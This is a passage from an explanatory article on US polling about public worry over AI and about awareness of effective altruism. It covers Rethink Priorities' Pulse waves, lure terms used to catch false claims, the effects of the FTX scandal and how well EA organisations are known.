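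The June 2023 poll by Jamie E and Moss shows the same gap within a single sample, so differences in panel or date cannot explain it. While 59% of adults agreed with a public statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, only about 32% worried about AI at least "a fair amount". "Concern" is a judgement people make when a pollster raises the subject, while daily worry is closer to how much it is on their minds. Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worry about other things, so it is hard to say whether 44% is a lot.

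Opinion on the pace of AI was fairly steady during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September.

The newer polls also support a modest version of the bipartisan claim. Most people in both parties are uneasy about AI, but Democrats feel it more strongly, much as in Wave 2. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was much wider in AP-NORC's September survey, at 76% to 54%, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, including 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans who were "very concerned".

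Later surveys give less support to Pulse's age pattern. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. In March, Quinnipiac found little difference between most generations. Young people may have become more worried since early 2025, or different groups may express concern depending on the question.

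The best evidence of change since Wave 2 comes from a question that Quinnipiac has repeated in the same words. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. By March, the share with no opinion had fallen from 18% to 11%, which matched much of the increase, and those expecting more good had fallen from 38% to 34%. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% in Quinnipiac's 2025 poll to 70% in its March 2026 poll.

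Extending this trend backwards with other pollsters' figures would be a mistake. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI, but a Monmouth University poll about two months earlier had put the figure at 9%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made it sound more threatening.

Daily worry about AI has probably risen since Wave 2. In the April 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. If it still holds, worry should have risen as expectations of harm grew. Pew's figures are a reason for doubt, because the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later. Pulse has not had a third wave, and nobody has asked a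 comparable sample the original worry question since April 2025.

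## How many Americans have heard of effective altruism

When Rethink Priorities shows US adults a list of terms and asks which ones they have heard of, about 12% tick "Effective Altruism". But 8% tick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a lure the researchers made up to measure how often people claim to have heard of something that doesn't exist.

Most of these people are probably not lying. In its report on the 2022 survey, Rethink Priorities suggested that people tick a term that sounds familiar, even if they are unsure, because they don't want to seem ignorant. Anyone who knows the words "effective" and "altruism" can also guess roughly what the phrase means, and may then feel they have heard it before.

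Some phrases attract more false claims than others, so subtracting the 8% from the 12% would not give the true figure. Only 5% ticked "Longtermism", a real term. To find out who has really heard of EA, the researchers ask people to explain it.

### Checking the claims

Respondents who tick the term say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and those who say yes write a short explanation. In Wave 1, according to Rethink Priorities, a trained person and the language model Claude Sonnet each rated every explanation by the same criteria. The team re-examined any they disagreed on. Explanations copied or paraphrased from elsewhere did not count.

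An explanation meets the stringent level if it clearly refers to a core idea of EA, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or if it names a person or scandal connected with the movement. The permissive level also includes explanations that hint at the core ideas in vaguer terms.

The check wrongly excludes people who once read about EA and forgot what it was, and wrongly includes some who guess well or look the term up. Rethink Priorities found signs of the second error in 2022, when 10.4% of the stringent group also claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term, compared with 2.8% of the whole sample. Removing everyone who made this claim would have cut the awareness estimates by about a tenth. The team later added safeguards against looking up the answer.

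| Survey | Claimed | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Wave 1 (2024) | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| Wave 2 (2025) | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

At least part of the decline in awareness of EA in the table probably comes from changes in the samples and the screening, because the share of people who claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a made-up term, also fell, from over 12% in October 2023 to 8% in Pulse. The two waves of Pulse are the most comparable surveys in the table, and Jamie E and Moss found no reliable change between them.

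One percent of US adults is more than 2.5 million people, but a survey reaches very few of them. Of the 4,890 respondents in Wave 1, 39 met the stringent level and another 34 met only the permissive level. Even in a simple random sample, a 50% result among 39 people would have a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points.

### YouGov's 22%

In October 2023, as the fraud trial of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried began, YouGov (2023) reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and another 17% were unsure. Familiarity had been higher, at 28%, in YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), a poll from the month FTX collapsed. That poll asked, "Are you familiar with effective altruism?"

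Moss replied on the EA Forum in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) that the 22% was "exceptionally unlikely" to be true. It was close to the 19% who had claimed to know the term in Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey, most of whom could not explain it well enough to pass the check. Rethink Priorities' own poll of about 1,300 people that same month suggested that the scandal had not made EA much better known since then. In that poll, 3% passed the permissive check, with an interval of 1.7% to 4.4%.

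The same poll showed some respondents the term with a definition and asked whether they knew the term, the ideas, both or neither. According to a footnote to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, about 15% said they knew the term, but only 5% said they knew both the term and the ideas. So a more precise question eliminated most claims of familiarity without requiring respondents to write an explanation.

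YouGov also found that 81% of people who had heard of EA approved of it. Moss considered this broadly in line with his team's results. But if only 3% of Americans really knew of EA, about six in seven of those who told YouGov they were familiar with it were not. They were mostly reacting to the definition YouGov had just given them, so the 81% is poor evidence of what informed people think.

### Who knows about EA

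In both waves, awareness of EA was highest among people with the most education and those aged roughly 25 to 45, and it rose with income. EA groups have long aimed their outreach at young, educated people. In Wave 2, men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA. Black adults were less likely than white and Asian American adults to know of EA in Wave 1, but the differences between racial groups were no longer reliable in Wave 2. Republicans were slightly less likely than Democrats to know of EA in Wave 1, and that gap also narrowed in Wave 2.

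Awareness of EA is much higher in some groups than in the country as a whole. Jamie E and Moss found that people who had attended one of 25 elite universities, including the 20 highest-ranked in the US, were more likely to know of EA than others who had been to university. In their Wave 1 post, they mention separate work at elite US universities that suggests average awareness there could exceed 10%.

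### Whether people like EA less when they know more

Among people in Wave 1 who met the permissive level, 70% felt positive about EA and 22% felt negative. Among those who met the stringent level, 51% felt positive and 38% felt negative. A reader of Jamie E and Moss's post asked why they hadn't pointed out that people seemed to like EA less the more they knew about it.

Moss answered that the levels measure how confident the coder is that someone has come across EA, not how much that person knows. A specific but badly mistaken explanation can count as stringent, while a vague one from a better-informed person may only count as permissive. The groups also overlap and are tiny. Mentioning the link between EA and FTX is enough to count as stringent, so that group is especially likely to include people who know EA through the scandal.

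The overlap makes the gap look smaller than it was. If the published percentages are close to the raw counts, about 15 of the 39 stringent respondents were negative about EA, compared with only one of the 34 who met just the permissive level. Nine people mentioned FTX in their explanations, and all nine were negative. Without them, about six of the other 30 stringent respondents were negative. That is still a higher rate, but the difference is only about five people.

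The gap was also much smaller in Wave 2, when 65–70% were positive and 20–28% were negative across the two levels. FTX probably explains most of the Wave 1 gap, and chance could explain the rest.

Moss thought it more notable that people who had never heard of EA were rarely negative after reading a short description of it. In Wave 1, 9% of them were negative, compared with 22% of people who already knew of EA. He cautioned that the two groups contain different kinds of people, and that those new to EA had read only one account of it. Nobody has tested whether learning more about EA makes people like it less. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen people more information, including the main criticisms, and comparing their opinions with everyone else's.

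### How much damage FTX did

In Wave 2, stringently aware people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap was similar among permissively aware people. Elsey told a reader of Jamie E and Moss's post that most permissively aware people with a negative view of EA knew of FTX.

He warned that EA's admirers would not necessarily turn against it if they learned about FTX, because some of the critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal. Rethink Priorities also suggests that people who already disliked EA may now cite FTX as a convenient example.

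Surveys from closer to FTX's collapse found little effect on the general public. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* (2023), a summary of several of them, reports that opinion among Americans who knew of EA stayed positive and may have improved. About 99% of these Americans did not mention FTX. On university campuses, 13 of the 233 students who had encountered EA brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. One commenter objected that the students had only explained what EA meant and where they had heard of it, so a student whose opinion had fallen because of FTX might not have said so.

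Members of the EA community reacted much more strongly, but a survey of the general public reaches very few of them. A December 2022 survey of the community found that satisfaction with the movement had dropped by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Among 951 members who rated their satisfaction before and after the crisis, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% gave a higher one. Over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures.

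### Reactions to a short description

At the end of each wave, people who had not heard of EA read a few sentences about it and said how they felt about the idea. The text defined EA, gave the example of comparing how much charities achieve per dollar, and named global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI as typical causes.

The share who felt positive fell from 64% in Wave 1 to 57% in Wave 2. The negative share also fell, from 9% to 7%, while the neutral share rose from about 27% to 36%. Jamie E and Moss call the change small but statistically detectable.

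Support fell in almost every group, but most among Republicans, older adults and people with less education. The positive share dropped from 59% in Wave 1 to 50% in Wave 2 among Republicans, and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. Among independents, it was 61% in Wave 1. Even in Wave 2, only 10% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats felt negative.

The friendly wording makes the level of support hard to interpret, since few people object to doing good effectively. In 2024, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned about 2,100 US adults to see the names of several ideas, descriptions of them, or both. People who saw only the names liked most of the ideas connected with EA, including EA itself, considerably less. More of them chose a neutral answer, probably because they did not know what the names meant.

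That experiment also included "Positive action", a deliberately vague movement for making the world better, as a baseline for how much people like anything that sounds kind. Pulse has no such baseline, so its 57% could reflect support for EA's particular approach or just general goodwill towards charity.

The same uncertainty affects Jamie E and Moss's advice on outreach. Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults liked the description more than average but were less likely to know of EA, which might make them promising audiences. The two researchers acknowledge that these groups might like other charitable ideas even more.

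### Organisations and public figures

Pulse also asks which organisations and people respondents have heard of. Almost all of these figures are unchecked claims. In the table, a dash means Jamie E and Moss reported no reliable change since Wave 1.

| Name | Known for | Claimed awareness, Wave 2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | Medical aid | 63% | – |
| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT | 62% | +7 |
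| Gates Foundation | Philanthropy | 59% | – |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of FTX | 20% | −2 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 18% | +2 |
| FTX | Collapsed cryptocurrency exchange | 16% | −3 |
| GiveWell | Finding cost-effective charities | 6% | – |
| Open Philanthropy | Grant-making | 4% | – |
| Giving What We Can | The 10% pledge | under 3% | – |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | about 1% | – |

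Jamie E and Moss class OpenAI as "EA-related" because EA has links with AI safety and EA ideas reportedly motivated some current or former board members. They do not mean that OpenAI belongs to the movement, and they attribute OpenAI's growing fame to ChatGPT. They expect public memory of FTX and Bankman-Fried to keep fading, but more people claimed to have heard of each of these than of EA itself (12%).

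The philosophers Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom are well known within EA, but only 1–2% of the public claimed to have heard of them. About as many claimed to have heard of "Jim Spacer", a made-up name, so Pulse cannot show that the public has heard of either philosopher at all. 12% claimed to have heard of Sam Harris, a podcaster who has promoted EA to a large audience.

People can also confuse a real organisation with another that has a similar name. A reader of Jamie E and Moss's Wave 1 post was surprised that The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, was the best-known EA organisation, and wondered whether people were thinking of the pop group The Human League. Another reader suggested they were thinking of the much more famous Humane Society, whose name many local animal shelters share. Moss agreed with the second reader. He would have expected The Humane League to be slightly less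 well known than GiveWell, judging by Google searches.

To save space, Pulse included a follow-up question to catch this mistake for only a few names, including Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. It asked people to pick what the organisation does from a list, and estimated awareness of both fell as a result. The figures for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which were not checked, would probably fall as well.

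### Whether the general public matters

The reader who asked about familiarity and dislike also questioned the point of measuring awareness among the whole public, and thought surveys of people in technology, policy or animal welfare would be more useful.

Moss agreed that such surveys would be valuable, and said Rethink Priorities would run them if someone paid. But he argued in the comments on Jamie E and Moss's post that public opinion also matters, because policies that elites support can still fail if the public opposes them, and ideas that spread among the public tend to reach elites. Some parts of the movement also want to involve ordinary people in the long run. He added that awareness figures help EA groups see where they lose potential members. For instance, groups need one remedy if women rarely hear of EA and another if women hear of it and dislike it.

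The figures were also useful after FTX collapsed, when some effective altruists thought the name had become so toxic that the movement should drop it. Moss pointed out that when hardly anyone has heard of EA, a worse reputation among those who have can do only limited harm to its standing with the general public.

That argument also strengthens the critic's point. If so few Americans know of EA, its reputation depends largely on the small groups that do, such as AI researchers, policy staff and students at elite universities. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* suspected that people in the technology industry and academia who know of EA but aren't part of it might view it much more negatively than the public does. Wave 1 of Pulse had only 73 verified respondents, far too few to test this.
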